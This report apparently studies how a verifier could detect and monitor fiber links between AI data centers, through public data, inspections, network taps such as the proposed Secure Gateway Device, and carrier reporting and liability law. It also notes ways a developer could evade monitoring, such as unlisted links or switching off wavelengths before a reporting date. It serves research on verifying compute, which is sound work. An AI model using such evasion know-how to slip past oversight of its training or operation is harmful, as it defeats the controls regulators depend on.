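In one test, Sahoo and Acharya checked whether networks lost routes within the same minute when a cable was damaged, which might mean that they depend on the same cable. They examined 12 pairs of networks around five incidents in 2024, all of which public information linked to the damaged infrastructure. None of the pairs had a matching failure. When they shifted the timing of the data at random, 44% of the trials produced a match by chance. They rejected the test, and a verifier should not expect to discover hidden links this way.

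Their other tests were more successful. In a public database where network operators list the buildings that house their equipment, they found one campus in Marseille that housed 153 of the operator pairs they studied. They also found that submarine cables come ashore in clusters. Near Tuas in Singapore, and near Chikura in Japan, 11 cable systems land within a single 25 km zone. A verifier could use such results to choose which landlords and landing station operators to ask about links. Sahoo and Acharya likewise recommend using public data to decide where a customer should demand attestation from carriers, and they warn that finding no sign of a shared route doesn't prove there is none.

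Official registers of buried infrastructure could fill some gaps. The British government's National Underground Asset Register (NUAR) puts pipes and cables on one online map, mainly so that excavation crews don't hit them. Highways Magazine's *NUAR reaches 90 roads authorities* reports that it covers over 80% of known underground assets, with data from more than 360 owners. A law passed in June 2025 will make the register statutory, but GDS's *What Royal Assent Means for the National Underground Asset Register* (2025) explains that the measures needed further legislation to take effect. Even a complete register would probably show that a cable exists but not which data centers use it.

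The European Union's Gigabit Infrastructure Act (2024) has a narrower scope. It excludes "cables, including dark fibre" from its definition of physical infrastructure, so a verifier could use its transparency rules to find a duct but not the fiber inside.

Any map also goes out of date as companies build new routes. Converge Digest describes a planned route of about 392 miles (631 km) between Columbus and Chicago, which the carrier Lightpath aims to complete in late 2028. About 327 miles will be new underground construction, and permits should reveal most of that. But the new section will have several conduits, so companies could later add cables without digging another trench.

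### Estimating how many links are missing

A verifier with two separate lists of links can estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Using the method for AI links is a suggestion made here, not an existing practice.

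Say the carriers report 200 links, and a search of permits independently finds 50, of which 45 are also on the carriers' list. The carriers thus reported 90% of the links found in the permits. If they reported the same share of all links, the total would be:

200 × 50 / 45 ≈ 222

About 22 links would then be missing from the carriers' list, and the permits would have identified only five of them. The verifier could use this estimate to decide whether to keep searching.

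The estimate assumes that a link missing from one list is no more likely than any other link to be missing from the second. That is plausible for clerical mistakes but not for deliberate concealment, since someone who hides a link from one list will probably try to keep it off the other. Hidden links could therefore exist even if the two lists matched perfectly.

### Records from landlords, suppliers and builders

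When a developer rents space in a shared data center, the landlord usually installs and bills for each cross-connect, a cable that joins one tenant's equipment to another company's. The landlord's list of cross-connects might include a connection to a carrier that the verifier had not thought to ask. If the developer owns the whole campus, it keeps the internal cabling records itself, so they are not independent evidence.

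A verifier could compare suppliers' delivery records with the developer's listed links. The A–B link needs 80 transponders, 40 at each end. If manufacturers' records showed 400 delivered to the developer and its listed links accounted for 320, the remaining 80 could light another link of the same size. They could also be spares in a warehouse, where an inspector could ask to count them. Purchases through resellers and replacements for failed units would make this comparison inexact. It would also miss links that a carrier lights with its own equipment.

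An inspector can use design drawings to decide where to look. Drawings for a new data center usually show the rooms where cables enter and the ducts that lead to them. The inspector should compare the drawings with the finished building, because contractors make changes during construction and owners add ducts later.

### Inspecting the points where cables enter

An inspection at the building can reveal a cable that is missing from every list. It works the same way for fiber from a carrier, a foreign company or the developer itself. The steps below are a suggestion based on how links are built:

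1. Inspectors use the plans to find every entry room and duct, then walk the outside of the site to look for others.
2. They count the cables at each entry and the strands in each cable.
3. They trace the strands to the panels where they connect to equipment.
4. The prover must show that each strand either belongs to a listed link or is unused.
5. Inspectors seal the unused strands and return without much notice to check the seals.

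A verifier could not determine capacity by counting cables alone. According to the Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025), new routes often use cables with 864 or 1,728 strands, while the A–B link needs only four. At 25.6 Tbit/s per pair, the C-band capacity calculated earlier for 800ZR equipment, a cable with 1,728 strands could carry about 22 Pbit/s, so an inspector who saw one would know only that its capacity was somewhere between zero and that figure.

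Tracing every strand takes time, and operators may not want strangers to touch working connectors, so inspectors may have to sample. If they traced 100 of the 1,728 strands at random, they would have a 21% chance of picking at least one strand of an unlisted four-strand link. If they sampled from the carriers' list instead, they would have no chance, because the link isn't on it. Inspectors could improve the odds by checking all the strands for light and then tracing only the lit ones.

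After finding a lit strand, inspectors would still need to learn where it goes. Measurements from A can't identify the building at the far end, so the verifier can ask the prover to arrange access there for a second inspector, who could watch for a test signal from A. If the prover can't or won't do this, the verifier has an unexplained link to investigate.

An inspection shows only what is at the site on the day of the visit. Someone could add a cable later, so the verifier would need cameras, seals or repeat visits. Inspectors would also have to look for antennas and other equipment that sends data without fiber.

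### Recording what crosses the boundary

Once inspectors know every route into and out of a data center, the verifier could install a tap on each one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed recent design, the Secure Gateway Device, to check whether a data center did only the work its owner declared. The device is mainly for sites that answer customers' requests.

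The device would intercept all traffic between the AI chips and the outside world. Data usually arrives encrypted, so the suggested position is just behind the equipment that decrypts it. From there it works as follows:

1. The device rewrites parts of each packet's header that could hide a message, and sends the packets on at fixed times so that their timing can't carry one either.
2. It computes a hash of the content.
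3. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate fiber.
4. A passive splitter on that fiber gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives.
5. The prover stores the original data. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the prover to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result.

The prover's main worry is that the verifier's equipment might send out secrets. The splitter lets the prover compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else left the site. Other splitters let the verifier check that the prover's equipment has not altered the hashes. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute, so neither can choose them alone.

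As a result, the two sides don't have to trust the same chip. The verifier relies on its own hash processor, and the prover relies on the device that controls when hashes leave. Both have to trust the splitters, but these contain no software.

The verifier also has to trust that all traffic passes through the device. Cankaya and colleagues say the whole design depends on this, but they leave the physical monitoring it requires to others. They also exclude undeclared data centers from their scope. The taps would therefore not find an unlisted link, but they would narrow the search, because the verifier would have to rule out other connections at one site instead of trying to list every link in the country.

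The Secure Gateway Device is still a design, and nobody has yet demonstrated the complete system in hardware. Its parts do have precedents. For example, Germany's main stock exchange uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic.

Training traffic would also be harder to store than customers' answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would send customers at most 1,260 PB a year, which it could store on about €22.5 million of hard drives. If A and B exchanged DeepSeek-R1's gradients every ten seconds, they would send about 4,200 PB a year in each direction, and storing each direction's traffic would cost about €75 million at the same price. The developer could try to recompute the gradients instead of storing them, but if even one bit differed from the original, the hash would be different.

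### What the taps would cost

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the cost of taps at the boundary and inside a data center. Traffic at the boundary is fairly light when a site mainly serves text. By Cankaya's calculation, 200,000 chips would send about 600 Gbit/s. To be cautious, the estimate allows for 100 times as much, or 60 Tbit/s:

| Item | Number | Price each | Total |
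|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | 300 | $450 | $135,000 |
| Programmable chips to process and hash the data | 150 | $5,000 | $750,000 |
| All materials | | | $885,000 |

That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a data center of this kind, xAI's Colossus 1.

Chips inside a data center exchange far more data than leaves it, so Cankaya proposes sampling the traffic between chips. Splitters would copy the light from every fiber between groups of chips, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recorder. For a group of 256 chips worth $12 million, this would cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of their value. Taps deeper inside the network would cost more, up to about 1.5% of the data center's price.

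Neither estimate is specifically for a long-haul training link. The A–B link would carry 32 Tbit/s, less than the 60 Tbit/s in the boundary example, which suggests that the basic hardware would cost less than a million dollars. But the transceivers in that example read short-range signals, not the coherent light used on long routes. If A had separate transponders, the taps could go on the short-range connections between the transponders and the routers. Those connections don't exist where coherent modules plug straight into the routers, as at Meta.

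Hashing all the traffic on the largest links would cost far more. Meta's 16 to 48 Pbit/s between pairs of regions is about 270 to 800 times the traffic in Cankaya's boundary example. If cost rose in proportion to traffic, the materials would cost $240 million to $710 million for each pair. This extrapolation is crude, but costs on that scale would make sampling attractive for such links.

Taps can also make a network less reliable. Cankaya calculates that diverting a tenth of the light would measurably increase failures across a large fleet of short-range links, some of which have little light to spare. Amplifiers might compensate for the lost light on a long-haul route, but operators would want tests before accepting the risk.

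### Could taps cover training across sites?

In an online exchange about a broader verification plan, a reader asked Cankaya whether the plan would have to ban training across several data centers. The reader thought the verifier couldn't otherwise be sure that data leaving one site went only to another monitored site. As an alternative, the reader suggested monitoring every site in the training run and requiring the hashes leaving one to match the hashes entering another.

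Matching would not prove that nobody copied the data along the way, a limit it shares with proof of transit, but it could still prevent an undeclared site from contributing to the run. Suppose an undeclared site C secretly received everything that A and B exchanged. C might obtain the model this way, but to help train it, C would have to send its own gradients into A or B. If both sites had complete taps, those gradients would produce hashes at the entrance that matched nothing a declared site had sent.

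Cankaya called training across sites a tricky case, because the links carry so much data and are hard to secure. Cankaya suggested putting passive taps on the fibers and recording one randomly chosen fiber at a time, so that the prover couldn't predict which one the verifier would see.

Random sampling could find steady violations quickly. If one of A–B's 40 wavelengths always carried undeclared traffic and the verifier recorded one random wavelength every hour, it would have a 46% chance of recording that wavelength within a day and a 99% chance within a week. The verifier would still have to recognize the traffic as undeclared, which might require the prover's records or a rerun of part of the computation. Short or occasional violations would be easier to miss.

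Cankaya also expected the problem to become less pressing, because future sites will probably be large enough for developers to pre-train a model at a single one. Sites are growing, but companies continue to connect them. Microsoft plans to expand its Wisconsin site and has linked it to Atlanta. Nvidia sells "scale-across" networking, which Data Center Frontier describes as a way to make data centers hundreds of kilometers apart operate more like one. In IEEE ComSoc's *Big Fiber’s $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes* (2026), the analyst Ron Westfall attributes the shift toward connected campuses to limits on the power grid, which a larger building would not remove.

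Given this construction, a verifier can't assume that large sites are self-contained. At sites such as Fairwater, it would need taps that can handle the links between data centers as well as the traffic to customers. Cankaya could still be right about pre-training, because companies may use the new routes for other work.

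## May a carrier disclose what it knows, and who is liable for an error?

In the United States, a carrier may generally tell a verifier about a customer's link if the customer agrees or a law requires it. Otherwise, federal privacy law or the customer's contract will often forbid disclosure. No US rule appears to require regular reports on the endpoints and capacity of long-haul links on land, although the FCC collects much of this information for submarine cables. If a carrier's statement proved wrong, a regulator could probably penalize the carrier more easily than a verifier could recover its losses. No court appears to have ruled on a carrier's attestation about an AI link, so the legal reasoning below about such links is untested.

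### Common carriage and private carriage

A common carrier offers a service to the public, or to a class of customers, without choosing among them. A private carrier chooses its customers and negotiates each contract. The Communications Act, the main US telecom statute, treats a company as a common carrier only for the services it offers without choosing among customers. Verizon can therefore be a common carrier when it sells ordinary telephone lines and a private carrier when it negotiates a fiber deal with Google.

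A dark fiber lease may or may not be common carriage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Is Dark Fiber a Regulated Service?* explains that the FCC regards such a lease as "wire communications" because the provider still owns, maintains and repairs the fiber, but can regulate it only if the provider offers it as common carriage. The firm describes the test for this as a matter of judgment. Signs of common carriage include advertising to the general public, short contracts, frequent changes of customer, and the same terms for everyone.

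A long dispute over whether dark fiber service is common carriage did not produce a clearer rule. In 1988, several regional telephone companies filed with the FCC the terms of multiyear dark fiber arrangements they had negotiated with particular customers. The FCC treated these as common carriage and refused to let the companies withdraw the service. In 1994, the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had not sufficiently supported its position. The FCC responded in 2008 by concluding that its record was inadequate to call the arrangements common carriage, and it vacated its earlier orders.

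Based on the law firm's indicators, a 20-year contract for fiber strands on a route built for one hyperscaler looks like private carriage, while a standard wavelength service that a carrier sells to any business looks more like common carriage. The difference affects which privacy rules protect the customer and whether the FCC could demand reports under its existing powers.

### What section 222 protects

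Section 222 of the Communications Act (*Privacy of customer information* in the U.S. Code) limits what a carrier may do with "customer proprietary network information". The definition covers the "quantity, technical configuration, type, destination, location, and amount of use" of a telecommunications service. For the invented A–B link, that would include almost exactly the facts a verifier would want: the 40 wavelengths, their rate of 800 Gbit/s, the two buildings and the average traffic.

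This protection covers companies as well as individuals. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines a customer as a "person or entity" to which the carrier is currently providing service. The word "currently" leaves some doubt about whether the protection covers records of a lease that has ended. Those records could be useful evidence of past links.

The definition's second condition is that the customer made the information available to the carrier "solely by virtue of the carrier-customer relationship". An order that names buildings A and B meets this condition, but a route drawing from before the developer became a customer probably doesn't. An OTDR trace is harder to classify, because the carrier took the measurement but knows whose fiber it is only from the order. A carrier would be unwise to disclose information just because it fails this condition, since section 222 also imposes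 a general duty to protect customers' proprietary information.

Section 222 allows disclosure in several situations:

- **The customer approves.** If the customer asks in writing, the carrier must disclose the information to anyone the customer names.
- **A law requires it.** A statute, a valid regulation or a subpoena could qualify. A request from a foreign government would not clearly do so, and a treaty might need a US law to put it into effect.
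- **The data is aggregate.** The carrier may disclose figures for a group of customers after removing their identities and individual characteristics.
- **Someone is misusing the service.** The carrier may act to protect itself, its users or other carriers from fraudulent, abusive or unlawful use.

The written request is probably the simplest route. A regulator could require every large AI developer to sign a request that names the regulator and applies to any carrier that serves the developer. The regulator could then present it to carriers the developer had not mentioned. If the developer signed a separate request for each carrier, it could leave one out.

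Aggregate figures would be less useful. A carrier could report the total capacity it sells between data centers in a state, but the verifier could not tell which sites were connected. If the carrier had only one or two such customers there, the total might also reveal too much about them to count as aggregate. The misuse exception also fits poorly, because it concerns harm to the carrier, its users or other carriers, and a carrier that disclosed data because it suspected a forbidden training run would be trying to protect the public.

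When carrier X leases part of a route from carrier Y, section 222 lets X use Y's proprietary information only to provide the service. The exceptions for customer approval and legal requirements are in a different subsection, which covers customer information. The developer's written request might therefore let X disclose the developer's order but not Y's drawings. A reporting law could avoid the problem by requiring X and Y to report separately.

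All of this assumes common carriage. If the A–B contract is private carriage, section 222 probably does not protect the developer's information, and the contract decides what the carrier may disclose.

### Other federal privacy laws

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also bars a company that provides an electronic communication service to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. There are exceptions, such as customer consent and emergencies. This ban would therefore stop a carrier from volunteering records to the FCC, but not to a private auditor or a foreign government. Section 222 or the contract might still forbid those disclosures.

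Under the Act, the government can compel the records by subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on what they contain. The Act does not list a general duty to file annual reports among these methods. It is doubtful whether the Act would apply, because an individually negotiated link may not be a service "to the public", but Congress could settle the question in any reporting law.

Two further laws concern measurement. The Wiretap Act restricts intercepting the contents, or substance, of a communication. A spectrum monitor that counts wavelengths does not acquire contents, but a boundary tap that copies data does. The developer, as a party to the communication, could consent to the tap. The pen register statute restricts devices that record addressing and routing information, again with an exception for the user's consent. It probably does not cover a counter that totals bytes, but it may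 cover a device that logs packet headers. A verifier that planned to install anything more than a power or spectrum meter would be wise to get the developer's written consent to each device.

### What owners of submarine cables report

The FCC's annual circuit-capacity report is the closest existing model for a report on AI links. It applies to companies licensed to land a cable in the United States and to common carriers with capacity on such a cable. According to the FCC's *Filing Manual for Section 43.82 Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026), each company reports by March 31 the capacity it held on the previous December 31, in Gbit/s to one decimal place.

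The report separates activated from non-activated capacity. Activated capacity includes capacity that customers use, capacity the company reserves for itself or for repairs, and unused capacity ready for immediate use. Activated capacity is close to what a verifier would call lit capacity and, like lit capacity, gives no information about traffic.

The FCC (2025) added two larger figures. Planned capacity is what the company intends the cable to have in two years. Design capacity is the theoretical maximum regardless of today's equipment, so it resembles potential capacity. If A–B ran under the sea, its owner would probably report 32,000 Gbit/s as activated and 19,200 as non-activated, because the C-band has room for 24 more wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s.

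The method also avoids counting leased capacity twice. Each company adds the capacity it owns to the capacity it leases from others, then subtracts what it leases out. Suppose Y owned a submarine cable with 51.2 Tbit/s and leased 32 Tbit/s of it to X. Y would report 19.2 Tbit/s and X would report 32 Tbit/s, which add up to the cable's full capacity. Carriers on land could use the same arithmetic.

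The FCC wants actual counts where possible. A company that has to estimate should use sampling with a margin of error of at most 1% at 95% confidence. For a link of 32 Tbit/s, a 1% error is 0.32 Tbit/s, or less than half of one wavelength. Companies must keep supporting records for three years, and FCC staff may audit any corporate records. But the report to the FCC describes a single day, so a developer could switch off wavelengths on December 31 and turn them back on in January.

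The 2025 order also extended the report to submarine cables between US points, such as routes to Hawaii or Alaska. Until then, the FCC had no information on who held capacity on most of these cables. It rejected objections that the burden would outweigh the benefit. The FCC's supporting statement, *Annual Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026), estimates that the capacity reports cost all companies together about $89,000 a year in staff time and $12,000 a year in legal fees.

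### Whoever lights the fiber

Submarine cables have the same dark fiber problem as links on land. The FCC order describes customers that obtain a fiber pair, attach their own submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), including the transponders, and run it with their own staff. Such a customer may have nearly as much control as a cable owner without holding a license. The order therefore requires license holders and common carriers to report their deals for fiber pairs and spectrum and whether they own or control SLTE.

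In June 2026 the FCC went further and decided to license the SLTE owners and operators themselves. Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026) explains that most will receive a blanket license without applying, though the exceptions include companies controlled by a foreign adversary and those with certain past violations. Blanket license holders will have to file capacity reports. Akin also notes that the place where a cable's optical signals become electrical has often moved from the beach to data centers well inland, so some of this equipment may already be in the buildings a verifier would care about.

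The telecom trade association INCOMPAS (2026) objected to further regulation before the FCC had completed its one-time collection of information about SLTE owners. The FCC admitted in 2025 that it didn't know how many SLTE owners and operators there were.

The rules took effect in stages:

| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| Annual report on international submarine cables | In force before the 2025 changes |
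| 2025 additions: cables between US points, planned and design capacity, fiber-pair and spectrum deals, SLTE ownership | In force since July 8, 2026, so the first full report should be due on March 31, 2027 |
| Exact cable routes | Existing license holders had to file by September 8, 2026, unless they obtained a waiver |
| One-time collection of information about SLTE owners and operators | Had not happened when INCOMPAS filed its comments in August 2026 |
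| SLTE licensing rules adopted in June 2026 | A few provisions took effect on September 25, 2026; the FCC delayed most of the rest indefinitely |

The July date comes from the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Submarine Cable License Rules* (2026). For the SLTE rules, the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces the Effective Date for Certain Submarine Cable* (2026) explains that the White House's Office of Management and Budget must review provisions that collect information before they take effect. The delayed provisions that the FCC (2026) lists include the section on foreign-adversary reports.

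A similar rule on land would require whoever runs the transponders to report lit capacity. On dark fiber that is the prover, and the carrier's report on the strands and endpoints would be a check on the prover's report.

### Why the rules stop at the shore

The FCC's power over submarine cables comes from the Cable Landing License Act of 1921. A company needs a license to land a cable, whether for common carriage or private use, and the FCC can attach reporting duties to that license. Long-haul fiber between Wisconsin and Georgia needs no such license. The FCC can demand information from common carriers under the Communications Act, but that power may not cover a private dark fiber contract.

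Existing data collections on land networks serve other purposes. The FCC (2024) requires home and business internet providers to report each location where they offer fixed broadband. The resulting map may show that a provider can serve a building, but not which other building a private fiber connects it to. A 2026 FCC proposal to simplify that collection still concerns availability and subscriptions. FCC outage rules cover large circuits on land, but companies report a circuit only when it fails.

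The FCC's *Reporting Requirements for U.S. Providers of International Services* (2017) ended reporting on international terrestrial and satellite circuits but kept the submarine reports. A regulator that wanted annual reports on A–B would probably need a new rule for common carriers and a new statute for everyone else. It might cover dark fiber more reliably by requiring large AI developers to file the reports, whatever kind of contract they have with their carriers.

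### Europe and China

European regulators have broader powers to demand information. Article 20 of the European Electronic Communications Code (2018) lets national authorities require companies that provide networks or related facilities to supply information they need for their duties under the Code. Requests must be proportionate, and the authorities must protect business secrets. But the authorities' duties under the Code do not include checking AI training, so a verifier might need a separate legal basis.

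The EU's main network-security law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, covers public telecom networks, cloud services and data centers. It requires their operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents, and it lets authorities inspect and audit them. It does not create a register of the links between data centers. EU privacy rules for public telecom services protect communications and traffic data, including those of companies, but a record of who owns a dark fiber strand contains neither.

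A related EU rule on energy use, Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, requires data centers themselves to report figures that include incoming and outgoing bandwidth and traffic if they have at least 500 kW of installed computing power. The figures cover a whole site and don't identify the far end of any link. The EU publishes them only in aggregate, but if the law let a verifier see a site's figures, they could still help it notice that the data center had far more bandwidth than its carriers had reported.

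The Chinese government controls the country's major carriers and can obtain information from them. A foreign verifier would face an obstacle in Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021), which forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate might be neither, but data that China classifies as "important" generally needs a government security assessment before it leaves the country, and officials could well put a map of fiber between AI sites in that category. A treaty would have to establish an approved channel for the data or let inspectors examine it inside China.

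### Confidentiality and the danger of a central map

Fiber contracts commonly contain a confidentiality clause that covers prices, routes and technical drawings. The clause usually allows disclosures that the law requires, often on condition that the carrier first warns the customer, who can then object. A carrier that wanted to cooperate voluntarily with a verifier would normally need the customer's consent. It might also be liable if it answered an official's informal request, because the law does not require it to answer. A reporting law should therefore state that compliance does not breach a contract, and should specify whether the carrier may tell the customer before an inspection.

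The submarine reports show how a regulator can use commercial secrets without publishing them. A company requests confidentiality by checking a box and certifying that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. It doesn't have to justify the request until someone asks to see the data. The FCC publishes combined figures but withholds an individual company's data if the company requested confidentiality. Under the 2025 rules, the agency can share confidential reports with the Department of Homeland Security, the State Department and the interagency committee that reviews foreign ownership, and it notifies the company when it does. Industry groups did not object, provided the data stayed confidential.

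Exact routes are more sensitive than capacity totals. License holders had to give the FCC the coordinates of each submarine cable and of the stations on land. According to the FCC's *The Office of International Affairs Provides Filing Instructions for the Route Position* (2026), the agency does not let the public inspect the precise locations near the shore and on land. In 2025 it also abolished a rule that let members of the public write to an applicant to ask where and when it would build a cable.

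A central map of AI links would be valuable to saboteurs and foreign intelligence agencies. A government database would give hackers such as Salt Typhoon one more target, and each agency that received a copy would add another.

A verifier could reduce the risk by collecting less. To decide whether two sites might train together, it needs their addresses and the link's capacity, but not the position of every amplifier hut. The carriers could keep the detailed drawings and send the verifier only a hash of each file. During an inspection, the carrier would produce the drawing, and the verifier would check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. This arrangement is a suggestion, not an existing practice. Under a treaty, the drawings could stay in the host country, since a rival state with the full routes would know where to cut the cables.

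In the US, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 exempts qualifying information that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security from public-records requests. It also restricts the use of that information in civil lawsuits without the company's consent. If a carrier volunteered its map under the Act, the government might therefore be unable to easily use the map as evidence against the carrier.

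### Why an outage credit is not compensation for a false statement

Carriers already promise customers money when a service fails, usually as a credit on the next bill. In the signed record for A–B, four wavelengths were off for three and a half hours on March 12. If each cost $10,000 a month and the contract gave a credit in proportion to the lost time, the developer would receive about $188:

4 × $10,000 × 3.5 / 744 hours in March ≈ $188

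The credit compensates the developer for service it paid for and didn't get. A verifier loses nothing from an outage that the carrier records accurately. If the record is false, the verifier might make a serious mistake even though the link worked perfectly and the carrier owed no credit.

Telecom contracts also typically cap the carrier's total liability, for instance at the previous 12 months' fees, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. These limits normally bind only the carrier and its customer, so a verifier that didn't sign the contract could argue that they don't apply to it. But a carrier that agreed to provide attestations would probably want a separate contract with the verifier, with its own cap. Courts often refuse to enforce such caps in cases of fraud and, in some places, gross negligence.

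### When a carrier owes a duty to a stranger

A US verifier that lost money and had no contract with the carrier would probably sue for negligent misrepresentation. State law governs these claims, and states differ on how far liability extends. Many courts follow section 552 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under that rule, a business that carelessly supplies false information for others' guidance can be liable for the financial loss of those who justifiably rely on it. It is liable only to the people or limited group that it meant to inform or knew its client would inform.

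Two New York cases, both with opinions by Judge Benjamin Cardozo, show the difference. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers and had them send a copy of their certificate to the buyer. The certificate overstated the weight by nearly 12,000 pounds, and the buyer overpaid by about $1,261. The court made the weighers compensate the buyer, even though the seller had hired them, because they knew the buyer would pay based on the certificate.

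In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the balance sheet of a company that was insolvent. A lender that the accountants had not specifically known about relied on the certificate and lost its money. The court refused to hold the accountants liable to that lender for negligence alone, since anyone might have relied on the balance sheet for any amount, but it left open a claim for fraud. A carrier that certified A–B's capacity to a named verifier would resemble the weighers, but it would resemble the accountants if the developer passed an old capacity statement to an investor without the carrier's knowledge.

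Section 552 also covers people who have a public duty to provide information. They can be liable to anyone the duty is meant to protect, for losses in the kinds of transactions it is meant to cover. A reporting law could affect a carrier's liability by stating whom the reports are for. If it named only the regulator, a private investor would have a weaker claim.

Even a successful claim covers only financial loss. A regulator that overlooked a forbidden training run because of a false certificate might have no lost revenue to claim, although the consequences could be serious. Ordinary liability law therefore gives carriers only a weak incentive to be accurate, and penalties would have to provide a stronger one.

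### False statements to a government

Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a federal crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the US government's jurisdiction, normally punishable by up to five years in prison. An honest mistake is not a crime under this law, but a manager who knew about the extra wavelengths and certified the lower figure anyway could be prosecuted. In its filing manual, the FCC warns companies about this law and about a separate offense of falsifying carrier records.

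The FCC can also punish companies without a criminal case. Under the 2025 order, "false or inaccurate certifications" are grounds for fines or loss of a license. Because the order lists "inaccurate" separately from "false", a company might face enforcement over an unintentional error, although the general limits on the FCC's power to fine would still apply. An officer of the company must sign the annual report, and the company remains responsible even if an affiliate filed it.

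The FCC chose a milder standard for the one-time SLTE collection. If a license holder can't find all of the information after appropriate checks, it may certify that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and explain what is missing. A rule on AI links could use both standards. The carrier would certify its own equipment's measurements without qualification, and information it learned from another carrier to the best of its knowledge.

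These powers are of little use to a foreign verifier. A false statement to a rival state's inspectors does not automatically fall within the US government's jurisdiction. A treaty could require each state to criminalize such statements under its own law, but the rival would still depend on the host state to prosecute.

### Trust services under EU law

The EU's eIDAS regulation covers companies that provide trust services, such as issuing certificates for electronic signatures. Under Article 13, a provider is liable for damage it causes intentionally or negligently by failing to meet its obligations under the regulation, even if the person harmed has no contract with the provider.

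The burden of proof depends on the provider's status. A qualified provider has passed an official assessment and is under closer supervision. If it breaches its obligations, the law presumes that it acted intentionally or negligently unless it proves otherwise. With a non-qualified provider, the person who suffered the damage must prove fault. Either kind can limit its liability by telling customers in advance how use of its service is limited, provided that third parties can also recognize those limits.

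A carrier would not become a trust service provider just by signing its own capacity records. It might buy a certificate for an electronic seal, the equivalent of a company stamp, from a provider. The provider would be responsible for issuing the certificate to the right company, but not for checking that company's claims. A qualified seal creates a legal presumption that the data came from the named company and is unaltered, but not that a claim in the data, such as A–B having 40 lit wavelengths, is true.

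A 2024 amendment may bring some capacity statements closer to the regulation's scope. It added a trust service for "electronic attestation of attributes" and defined attributes to include the characteristics of an object. A company that verified link capacities and issued attestations for a fee could argue that it was providing this service. It is untested whether the legislators meant "object" to include an optical link. If they did, a verifier might prefer to buy attestations from a qualified provider, because the verifier would then not have to prove the provider's negligence after a breach.

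### A carrier certifies the wrong capacity

Suppose the carrier runs the transponders on A–B. On June 1 it certifies the link's lit capacity as 32 Tbit/s, using an inventory last updated on March 31. The inventory omits 20 wavelengths that the carrier lit for the developer in April, because a clerk had not yet entered the order. The true figure is 60 × 800 Gbit/s, or 48 Tbit/s.

In this example, a rule requires a boundary tap on any link above 40 Tbit/s. An independent auditor relies on the certificate and clears the link without one. When the error comes to light, the auditor has to repeat its work at a cost of $500,000. Whether it can recover that money from the carrier depends first on the exact wording:

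| Wording of the certificate | Accurate? | Who would probably bear the auditor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| "A–B had 32 Tbit/s of lit capacity on June 1." | No | The carrier, if it was careless and owed the auditor a duty |
| "Our inventory of March 31 shows 32 Tbit/s." | Yes | The auditor, unless the carrier knew about the change and misled it |
| "We read the terminals on June 1 and found 32 Tbit/s." | No, and nobody read them | The carrier, which also invented the check |
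| "A–B had at least 32 Tbit/s on June 1." | Yes | The auditor, since the statement set no upper limit |

If the carrier used the first wording and addressed the certificate to the auditor for this inspection, the case resembles that of the bean weighers, and a court might well find a duty of care. If the carrier instead wrote the figure for the developer's network planners, who forwarded it without asking, the auditor's claim would be much weaker. If the law required the certificate, the auditor would also have to show that the law was meant to protect auditors as well as the regulator.

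The auditor would also have to prove carelessness. That looks fairly easy here, since the carrier could have read the capacity from its own terminals. On dark fiber the carrier would have had no such reading, but certifying a lit capacity it could not know might itself be careless.

The carrier would then examine what the auditor knew. If the developer had already given the auditor a log listing 60 wavelengths, the auditor could hardly claim to have justifiably relied on a certificate for 40. A court might reject the claim or reduce the damages, depending on the state. The auditor's position would be stronger if it had compared the certificate with the developer's log and the log contained the same error.

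A contract could change the amount the auditor recovers even if the carrier was clearly at fault. If the auditor had paid the carrier $50,000 a year for certificates and agreed to a cap of one year's fees, it would recover at most $50,000 and bear the other $450,000 itself. The auditor could negotiate a higher cap, but the carrier would probably charge more for the certificates or insist on the second wording.

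The regulator, by contrast, doesn't need to show a financial loss. If its rule resembled the FCC's, it could seek a penalty for an inaccurate certification. Criminal liability would require more, such as proof that the officer who signed knew about the 20 new wavelengths. If the carrier had only sealed the certificate electronically in the EU, the seal would help prove who issued it, but ordinary national law would probably decide whether the carrier had to pay for the error.

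A certificate that overstated the link's capacity would instead hurt the developer. Suppose A–B had shrunk to 24 Tbit/s, the certificate still listed 32, and the rule required a tap above 30. The developer might pay for a tap it didn't need. Because it would know its own order history better than the auditor did, it would have a harder time than the auditor explaining why it relied on the certificate. Its service contract with the carrier would probably also cap the claim or exclude it as an indirect loss.
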